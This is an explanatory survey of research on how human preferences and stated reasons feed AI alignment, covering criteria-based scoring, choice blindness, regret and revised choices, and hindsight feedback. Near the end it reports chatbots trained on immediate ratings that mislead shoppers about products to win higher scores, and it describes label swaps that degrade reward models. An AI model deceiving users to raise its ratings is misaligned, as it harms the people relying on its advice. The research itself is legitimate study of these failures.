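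No single score can predict everyone's choices when people disagree, so a fairer standard for the 60% accuracy is how often two participants agree with each other. Hitzig and colleagues chart this rate but don't give the number in their text, so the comparison here is a rough estimate. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a score that matches the majority on 75% of pairs would predict an individual's choice 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time, close to the reported result. Two random participants would agree 58% of the time, and even a score that always matched the majority would be right only 70% of the time. On these assumptions, the criteria predict someone's choice about as well as another participant's choice would, and achieve half of the possible improvement over guessing. Real splits vary from pair to pair, so the true level of agreement could be quite different.

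The 61% for the original replies is harder to explain. The criteria came from the same people who had ranked those replies, and the replies' scores were further apart, which should have made prediction easier. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of replies are too different for a simple comparison. The crowd's ordering may have been more reliable in the second study, where the new participants alone could have supplied about 42 rankings per prompt, compared with about 17 in the first. Or the criteria may predict choices between versions of one popular reply better than choices between replies that express different opinions, in which case the 61% is the better estimate of how well they predict preferences on contested questions.

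The rewriting also makes the second study less informative about values. People might have preferred a reply that met more criteria because they cared about those criteria, or because it was more thorough. Comparing the rewrite with added criteria to the generic rewrite could help separate these explanations, but the reported figures combine all three pairs of replies.

### Why did removing the conflicts cost nothing?

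The core set has about a quarter as many criteria as the full set and no deliberate conflicts, yet it predicted equally well. We would expect this result even if the conflicts mattered a lot, so it is weak evidence that people mostly share a few criteria. The crowd's ordering averages people's rankings, and the full score averages their ratings, so opposing views largely cancel out in both. A criterion that decides every choice for a fifth of participants might hardly affect either average. The two sets also ordered the new replies the same way in about 90% of pairs, so their accuracy could not have differed by much. A better test would predict each person's choices from their own ratings and check whether this works better than using the average ratings.

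The ready-made criteria have a large influence on the scores. A ready-made criterion with 17 raters counts about twice as much as an equally well-rated criterion written by a participant, because only the participant who wrote it rated it. A concern that nobody anticipated when drafting the ready-made criteria therefore gets less weight, even if many participants would have shared it. Hitzig and colleagues add that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what participants wrote.

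Cleaning could also remove values. The language models discarded some criteria as "excessively subjective", and these might include sincere wishes that are hard to check, such as wanting a reply to feel kind. Releasing the full set lets other researchers question how the core set was made, but the full set had already gone through this first round of cleaning.

Still, criteria have an advantage over a reward model's single score because people can inspect and dispute them. In one example, a parent wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, and a core criterion was that the reply should encourage the parent to express unconditional love. GPT-5's reasoning version met this criterion, but the chat version didn't. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote that norm can delete the criterion and see whether the reasoning version still scores higher. The criteria explain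 the difference in scores, but not necessarily why a person would prefer one reply. Participants rated the criteria after ranking the replies, so they may have been justifying choices they had already made.

### Preferences that are hard to write down

Some of the wrong predictions may come from preferences that people share but can't easily express. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a shared preference written criteria can capture in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments of them, including votes on jokes, acceptances of academic papers and editors' choices of news stories. AI models proposed criteria that might distinguish the preferred texts. The researchers then compared a model that used only scores on these criteria with one that also learned from the texts.

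They measured accuracy with AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the model with the full text scored 0.792. The criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of the preference that the full model could predict. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria captured at least 85% overall, though the gap was larger for some individual tasks. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Criteria generally worked best for experts' selections and worst for votes by a community. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment.

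Spangher and colleagues tried to close the gap with more criteria, better wording and more capable AI judges, but it remained. When the full model and the model that used criteria disagreed about which academic paper in a group had been highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

AI models proposed the criteria after studying which texts had succeeded, so criteria written by the public might capture even less. But preferences about CoVal's prompts may be easier to describe than what makes a story good. Someone who wants a chatbot to stay neutral about politics, for example, can say so in a sentence. The results therefore show that criteria can miss shared preferences, but they can't be used to estimate how much CoVal's criteria missed.

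### Asking which value is wiser

CoVal deals with conflicting criteria by averaging them or dropping some. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead asked people how different values fit together. They defined values as criteria for choosing that are not merely a means to an end. When choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, you might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only intimacy reflects something you value.

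The study involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three prompts: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a son do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised the answers in a "values card", which the participant could edit.

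Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. In one, a parent who had tried to instil discipline decides it is better to spark curiosity. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. Where most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, so if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, the support for B also counts towards C.

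Participants liked the process. When shown their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% said theirs was placed fairly. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier write-up of the study, reports that disagreement about which of two values was wiser eliminated only 2 of 71 potential arrows between values. In some cases, a Republican and a Democrat who had supported different values both judged a third one wiser.

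That level of agreement is less impressive because the researchers designed the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to GPT-4's storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They could test for it by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions for every pair of values and checking whether people still favour the same value.

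The interviews could also produce agreement by leaving out what people disagree about. One participant began by calling abortion murder. GPT-4 eventually gave her a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but objected that encouraging people of other faiths to follow their religion would violate her own. GPT-4 responded that the card was only about her values and repeated the question. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting the value. The card referred to religious beliefs in general, so a Muslim participant could have endorsed it too. The graph would then have recorded the two as agreeing, despite her objection.

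Another result has a similar problem. Participants considered cards from a different prompt wise for their own prompt about as often (38.3%) as cards from the same prompt (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But cards that fit prompts about abortion, homework and a riot equally well may be too general to guide a chatbot's response to any of them.

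The study also relies on normative assumptions. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "abortion is murder" as an ideological statement and look for a value behind it, but the statement itself might be what matters most to the participant. They also count a change of mind as evidence of wisdom, whereas in CoVal a participant's ratings carry weight whether or not the participant would still endorse them after hearing from others.

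The study did not test whether the cards predict which replies people prefer. Participants endorsed descriptions of values, and nobody had used a chatbot trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has real consequences that some people dislike.

### From public disagreement to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI had already used the rankings and explanations from CoVal's first study to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

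The 80% is well above the 61% that CoVal's full set of criteria achieved in predicting the crowd's ordering of the original replies. The two figures may measure agreement differently, but the gap suggests that a model can predict people's choices without the criteria they wrote. The 80% doesn't mean that people endorse 80% of the Spec. The Spec leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted it.

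Researchers and a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec to reduce the disagreements, and OpenAI reviewed them internally. One adopted change made clear that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political manipulation. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still prohibits this tailoring.

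Participants had ranked replies to individual prompts, so OpenAI learned little from the rankings about what they would think of millions of personalised political messages. Someone could want a chatbot to write one persuasive letter to a neighbour and still oppose a system that did this for every voter. Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI postponed allowing it until it had better safeguards, but did not reject it in principle.

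## Do people's explanations report what moved them?

Annotators usually give their reasons after they have chosen, as CoVal's participants did when they rated criteria after ranking the replies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much such explanations depend on the choice by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made, without telling them so.

### Explaining the wrong reply

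Wu recruited 50 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a dataset that Anthropic had published. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one reply and asked why it was better. Four of the ten times, the page showed the reply the participant had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

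Language models then sorted the explanations by which reply they described, with some manual checking.

| The participant's explanation | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was the wrong reply | 18 |
| Described the reply they had picked, which was no longer on the screen | 69 |
| Described the reply they had rejected | 42 |
| Was too vague to match either reply | 71 |

One participant picked a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that reply's "specific and accurate information". A typical vague explanation was "Good response. I like it".

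The 91% figure makes people's explanations look worse than the table does. Only 21% of the explanations clearly justified the rejected reply. Of the 111 explanations that were neither objections nor vague, 62% described the reply the person had actually picked. A different reply was in front of these people, so they must have remembered something about their pick and weren't just making up reasons from the text on the screen. What they remembered may not have caused their choice.

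The design also made the swaps hard to notice. Participants saw both replies while choosing but only one while explaining. Professional annotation platforms often show both throughout. The texts were unfamiliar, and many of the choices may have been close. Participants agreed with the dataset's original annotators only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu also swapped labels in training data to see how wrong choices would affect reward models. Swapping 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Swapping 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies, while halving the gap for a larger model took 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of damage. But the human experiment doesn't show that annotators produce such labels, because participants had already clicked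 on their real choice when the page swapped the replies, which doesn't happen in an ordinary dataset.

### Stockings, faces and moral opinions

In *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

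People also gave credit to things that made no difference. In another of the experiments, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect as the others reported. This suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of what moves readers, much as a language model can write a plausible reason for an annotator's choice without any information about the annotator.

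Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that the stockings experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she was looking for the finest knit and thought the last pair had it, even though she was wrong about the knit and didn't know that the pair's position had influenced her.

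*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the technique of swapping people's choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% including those they mentioned later. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

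Some people gave reasons that fitted only the swapped face, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the new photograph. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues suggest that this similarity could cast doubt on explanations of real choices too. But a remembered reason and an invented one can sound alike, so the similarity doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons.

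People did better at noticing changes to their recorded moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper strip then reversed two of the statements and left the ratings in place. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once and 47% in all. Even so, 53% of participants argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original view at least once.

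Participants with stronger opinions noticed more reversals, but they still missed nearly a third of those made to answers at the very end of the scale. Personal importance may not explain the higher detection rate. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents immediately noticed 11.1% of swaps when the choice concerned them personally and 9.5% when it didn't.

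### Noticing without saying so

The experiments above mostly counted a swap as missed if the participant didn't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that people often notice and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight choices per person. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out 83% of the unmentioned swaps from a sheet of pairs. In a second experiment, with black-and-white photographs of faces, participants picked out 29% of the unmentioned swaps. In both experiments, people's pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when they saw a swapped picture, even if they said nothing about it.

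Ten people in the first experiment never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had explained the picture in front of them anyway. One person first reacted with "Huh? I did not choose that", then gave reasons for choosing the picture.

Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't mention. This may be too high, because once people knew about the trick, they could have worked out which pairs were swapped by remembering the picture on the screen and realising that they liked the other one better. But the test probably also missed some swaps that people had noticed and not mentioned, since participants in the second experiment later failed to identify nearly half of the swaps that they *had* mentioned at the time.

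| What people judged | Experiment | People | Swaps | Mentioned at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, online | Wu | 50 | 200 | 9% |
| Faces, with a card trick | Johansson and colleagues | 120 | 354 | 13% |
| Moral statements, with a paper strip | Hall and colleagues | 160 | 271 | 41% |
| Photographs, on a computer | Grassi and colleagues | 41 | 328 | 56% |
| Faces, on a computer | Grassi and colleagues | 23 | 184 | 60% |

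The two experiments with faces gave 13% and 60%, so the procedure must matter a lot. One difference is the number of swaps, which matters because people speak up more as swaps accumulate. Only 24% of participants in the photograph experiment mentioned the first swap. So we can't treat Wu's 91% as a measure of how weak annotators' preferences are.

Some of Wu's participants had noticed too. Nine never objected to a swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because an annotator who notices and says nothing supplies the same data as one who doesn't notice. But it does matter for interpreting explanations, because someone who politely goes along with an apparent computer error shows us little about how they explain choices they really made.

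### A missed swap is not a missing preference

People who really miss a swap may still have had a preference. They may have forgotten which reply they picked, trusted the page over their own memory, or liked something about both replies. But *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, in which 88 people noticed 40.5% of swaps, argues that forgetting alone does not cause people to miss them.

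Suppose the annotator judging replies to an ill person gives frankness a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 1. She picks the frank, brief reply C, worth 2, over the detailed, evasive reply D, worth 1. If the next page presents D as her choice and she praises its detail, her explanation is wrong about her choice but right about something she values. A developer who believed she chose D for its detail would wrongly conclude that she values detail more than frankness, but would be right to conclude only that detail counts in a reply's favour.

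Asking her to choose between C and D again, which Wu leaves for future work, could show whether she had a preference. It would be better to wait a while after her explanation, because Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in earlier studies liked a rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their choice. More settled preferences may be harder to change. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 56 people in Argentina noticed 40% of the changes to their answers, and nobody who started with a preferred presidential candidate switched to another.

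### How accurate are ordinary explanations?

The experiments with stockings and swapped faces show that explanations can be wrong, but they are unusual cases. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy in more ordinary choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each participant's choices.

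The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films, where 1 is a perfect match. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding those people still left averages of 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and were paid to guess the weights accurately. Their guesses were less accurate than the reports of the person who made the choices, so people probably weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

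These results are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes they had been shown, and position wasn't one of them. Someone may know how they weighed the things they were considering and still miss an influence that never occurred to them. Chatbot replies also don't come with nine rated attributes, so an annotator has to work out which features to mention before weighing them.

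One contrary result comes from a student thesis by Farber (2026), in which 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that had influenced them most, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. However, 27 choices are not many for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered to a person, so some of the mismatches may be errors in those estimates.

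### When giving a reason changes the choice

Asking people for reasons can also affect what they choose. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had students rate five posters and take one home. According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the others were a cartoon and photographs of cats with funny captions. Half the students first explained what they liked or disliked about the posters, and the rest explained why they had chosen their degree subject. Of those who explained their degree choice, 95% took a painting. Those who had explained their views of the posters were more likely to take a humorous one, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

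Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who think about reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a caption is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with. Consistent with this, an earlier experiment by Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, found that students who analysed why they liked or disliked strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't, though only 49 students took part.

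Wu's participants chose before they knew which choices they would have to explain. Annotators who must justify every choice, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, know in advance that they will need a reason. They might favour replies with merits that are easy to name, such as a clear list, over replies with a better tone. A reward model trained on their choices and reasons could look more consistent while missing more of what the annotators care about. Developers could test for this by randomly assigning some annotators to give reasons and others to choose without giving any.

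### A reason as a commitment

All these experiments treat a reason as a report of what caused a choice. But a reason can be wrong about the cause and still matter. Suppose the annotator picked a frank reply because it was on the left, but sincerely says she picked it because it was frank. Frankness may still be a standard she accepts for this choice and later ones. A teacher might say he lowered a student's mark because she cited no sources, when he really did it because he was in a bad mood. Having given that reason, he still ought to lower the mark of the next student who cites no sources, or explain why that case is different.

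If the annotator's sentence means that frankness caused her choice, it makes sense for a developer to train a reward model so that frankness explains the choice, as ReCouPLe does. If the sentence expresses a commitment to frankness, the developer can use frankness as a criterion for new replies without assuming that it explains the old choice. The difference matters most if the annotator keeps praising frankness and picking evasive replies. Those choices show that her reason is wrong if it was meant as a cause, but if it was a commitment, they may be lapses that she might want help avoiding.

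People can give a reason sincerely without being committed to it. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, many people argued convincingly for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. If every sincere argument were binding, they would be committed to both sides. Hall and colleagues also think some of the reversed opinions might have lasted if nobody had revealed the trick. A commitment therefore has to be something the person would stand by after seeing the conflict.

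The two readings predict different responses to further questions.

| What a developer could do | If the reason reports the cause | If the reason is a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the frankness of the replies | Her choice tends to change | Her choice may stay the same |
| Show her new pairs without mentioning her reason | She usually picks the franker reply | She may not |
| Remind her of her reason, then show her new pairs | She usually picks the franker reply | She picks it even when she is drawn to the other |
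| Show her an earlier choice that conflicts with her reason | She says that something else mattered more that time | She corrects the choice or states an exception |

A reason can also be both, or neither. If her stated reasons change from week to week and she drops them as soon as they become inconvenient, a developer can learn little from them on either reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits with the person's related attitudes. These tests can expose answers with no real preference behind them, but they don't always separate what caused a choice from what the person is committed to. Consider an annotator who always picks the longer reply and always says it was more accurate. Her reason is stable, and if longer replies usually are more accurate, it predicts her choices well. Giving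 her a choice between a short, accurate reply and a long, inaccurate one would show which feature moves her. If she picks the long one, then learns of its errors and asks to change her answer, she is committed to accuracy even though length had moved her.

The existing evidence covers little of this. Morris and colleagues' results support the causal reading when people choose between options with listed attributes. CoVal's scores pooled many people's criteria, so they can't show whether individuals follow their own. The swap experiments described here didn't test whether people would accept being held to their reasons.

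Such a test would need care, because people may stick to a reason just to appear consistent. The test would be more convincing if they kept to the reason even when it put them at a disadvantage, or after learning that something else had caused their choice. Suppose a developer shows the annotator that she has mostly been picking whichever reply was on the left. She might say the replies were all much the same to her, or she might ask to go back and change every choice where she had passed over the franker reply.

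## When people regret or revise a choice, which judgment counts?

When an annotator asks to change an old answer, the developer has two conflicting judgments. The later one may reflect more thought, and she may have learned something since the first. But people regret their choices for several reasons, and only some of these show that the first choice failed to express what they valued.

### Regret without a mistake

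Suppose the annotator picked the frank, brief reply C over the detailed, evasive reply D for the seriously ill person, and now wishes she hadn't. Regret here means the feeling, not the quantity of the same name in reward learning. The table lists four possible explanations.

| Why she regrets picking C | Did the choice misrepresent her values at the time? | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
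| The patient stopped treatment, though she would pick C again knowing only what she knew then | No | She cares whether patients continue treatment |
| She knew the patient didn't want a prognosis and gave this too little weight | Yes | The patient's wishes matter more to her than the choice suggested |
| She meant to click on D | Yes | She preferred D |
| Her father has since fallen ill, and she now cares more about comfort | No | Her values have changed |

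"I wish I'd picked D" fits every row. A bad outcome can also change what she believes. If she learns that blunt news often makes patients stop treatment, she may pick D next time without her values changing. A developer could ask whether she would make the same choice again knowing only what she knew then, though people don't always remember what they knew.

Treating every regretted choice as an error would distort the data. Suppose frank replies help 80% of patients and upset the other 20%, and the annotator counts each benefit as 1 and each upset as −2. A frank reply is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, so she is right to pick it over a reply worth 0. She will still regret the outcome one time in five. If the developer reversed her labels in those cases, she would seem unsure about a policy she fully supports.

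### Savage changes his mind

The best-known case of someone calling their own choice a mistake dates from a symposium in Paris in May 1952. The statistician Leonard Savage was there to present his theory of rational choice, in which people choose the gamble with the highest expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the worth of each outcome multiplied by its probability. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that the economist Maurice Allais gave Savage two hypothetical choices over lunch, and that Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms.

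The table shows a common version of the gambles, as prizes in a lottery with 100 tickets. The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

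Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. *The Noble Savage* (2010), an essay on the paradox, reports that over half of Allais's respondents and about a third of the essayist's students had these preferences.

Let $u$ be the worth of each prize, in millions of dollars. Choosing Gamble 1 implies

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0), \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

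Choosing Gamble 4 implies

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0), \quad \text{so} \quad 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

These contradict each other, so the feasible set is empty if we assume expected utility. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both gambles. Weber notes in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that, under the theory, this removal should not change anyone's preference.

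Savage later changed his mind after picturing the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice makes no difference in either situation. If one of the first 11 comes up, both situations offer the same choice, between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. He preferred the certain money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers. He compared himself to a car buyer who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, then realises that he would never pay that much for one if he already owned the car.

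Savage could have restored consistency by changing either choice. If $u(0) = 0$, the revision he made implies that $u(5)$ is less than 1.1 times $u(1)$. Switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead would have implied that $u(5)$ is more than 1.1 times $u(1)$. The choice he changed therefore determines whether we infer that the extra $4 million adds less or more than a tenth of the utility he gets from the first $1 million.

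He could also have kept both answers. Allais thought a prudent person might reasonably give special weight to certainty, which only Gamble 1 offers. Someone who chooses Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after giving up a sure million, and may feel much worse than someone who wins nothing with Gamble 4. If that feeling counts as part of the outcome, winning nothing is worse in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4, and the two answers no longer contradict each other.

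### Do other people call it an error?

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave people choices designed to produce violations of decision-theory axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people written arguments for and against their choices. They found few revisions, but their study had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, criticise this early work for its small samples, its weak or missing incentives, and procedures in which the experimenter often guided people's revisions.

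Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They first showed 110 people, mainly students, six rules of rational choice, using coloured circles to stand for gambles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time but accepted deliberately senseless opposites of the rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

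Participants then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

Two of the rules apply to Allais's gambles. Under branch independence, if two gambles offer the same chance of the same prize, replacing that prize with another in both should not change which gamble you prefer. Under independence, which is broader, mixing both gambles with the same third gamble should not change your preference either. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people. The percentages in the table are shares of conflicts, not of people.

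| Response to a conflict | All six rules, lab | Branch independence, lab | Independence, lab | Independence, online | Opposite of independence, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 55% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 0% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 41% | 47% | 40% | 41% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
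| Number of conflicts | 468 | 22 | 96 | 471 | 216 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a choice that someone changes to fit a rule as a mistake. The first column supports Savage, because people changed their choices more than three times as often as they gave up the rule. The last two columns support him less, because online, people who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as others did to fit independence. Some of them may have been matching their answers to whatever rule was on the screen.

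Revising a choice does not always seem to be a sign of careful thought. Online participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped independence in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Some of the 40% who left conflicts alone online may have done so because they were tired of the task, not because they stood by both judgments.

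Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for the fact that one person could supply several conflicts, and found that only two rules attracted significantly more revisions than their opposites. One was transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The other was that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. So the evidence that people see their violations as errors is strongest for rules that Allais's gambles don't test.

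Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design favoured the rules, because seeing a senseless rule may make a sensible one look better and because only people who had accepted a rule could reconsider it. They left out the senseless opposite rules, displayed the gambles so that people could compare what each would pay for the same random number, and let all 237 participants revise their answers. Only 40% wanted the branch independence rule to determine their choices, compared with 82% in the original laboratory study.

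They called a violation intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and rejected it, and a mistake if the person accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit. Across four rules, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Intentional violations of branch independence also outnumbered mistakes. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's table could not include people who rejected a rule from the start. But together they suggest that the number of "mistakes" researchers find depends heavily on which people are asked to reconsider and what those people are shown.

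The arguments people hear also affect how they revise their choices. In a larger version of Slovic and Tversky's test, 147 people chose between Allais-type gambles for real money, then read an argument against the choices they had made. Of those who had broken Savage's principle, 53% switched to following it. Of those who had followed it, 36% switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument. The share of participants who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after. Savage persuaded himself with one argument, but a different argument might have persuaded him of something else.

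### Asking people after they see the consequences

People can find new arguments by reflecting on a choice, and over time they can also learn new facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given straight after a conversation reward a chatbot for raising people's hopes. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot convinces her that a model is 90% likely to have 8K, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the advice highly. If the chatbot answers honestly, she buys nothing, which is worth 0. Training on her expectations therefore favours the lie, although the purchase is actually worth −1 to her.

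Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until a language model has simulated what the shopper does after the conversation and what happens next. The evaluator then judges the advice with that information. The simulation can be wrong, but if the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcomes, making the television sound better than it is won't raise the chatbot's rating.

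To test the method with people, Liang and colleagues gave 200 online participants a shopping task with an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half consulted a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the rest consulted one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether anything they had bought met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

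| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for a chatbot that harmed its users on average and one that helped them. This is strong evidence that later judgments can correct earlier ones when someone has been misled about a fact. It is weaker evidence about learning values, because the researchers told participants what to want, and a language model rather than people supplied the feedback for training both chatbots. The shoppers' second ratings deserve more trust because the shoppers wanted the same thing throughout and knew more the second time.

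Luck also played little part, because the chatbot had the information about each product. In the earlier example of the frank reply that helps 80% of patients, if each harm counted as −10 instead of −2, the reply's average value would fall from 0.4 to −1.2, and a safe reply worth 0 would be better. An evaluator who saw one simulated outcome at a time would still prefer the frank reply in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model would give it the higher score. Showing the evaluator all the likely outcomes and their probabilities might help.

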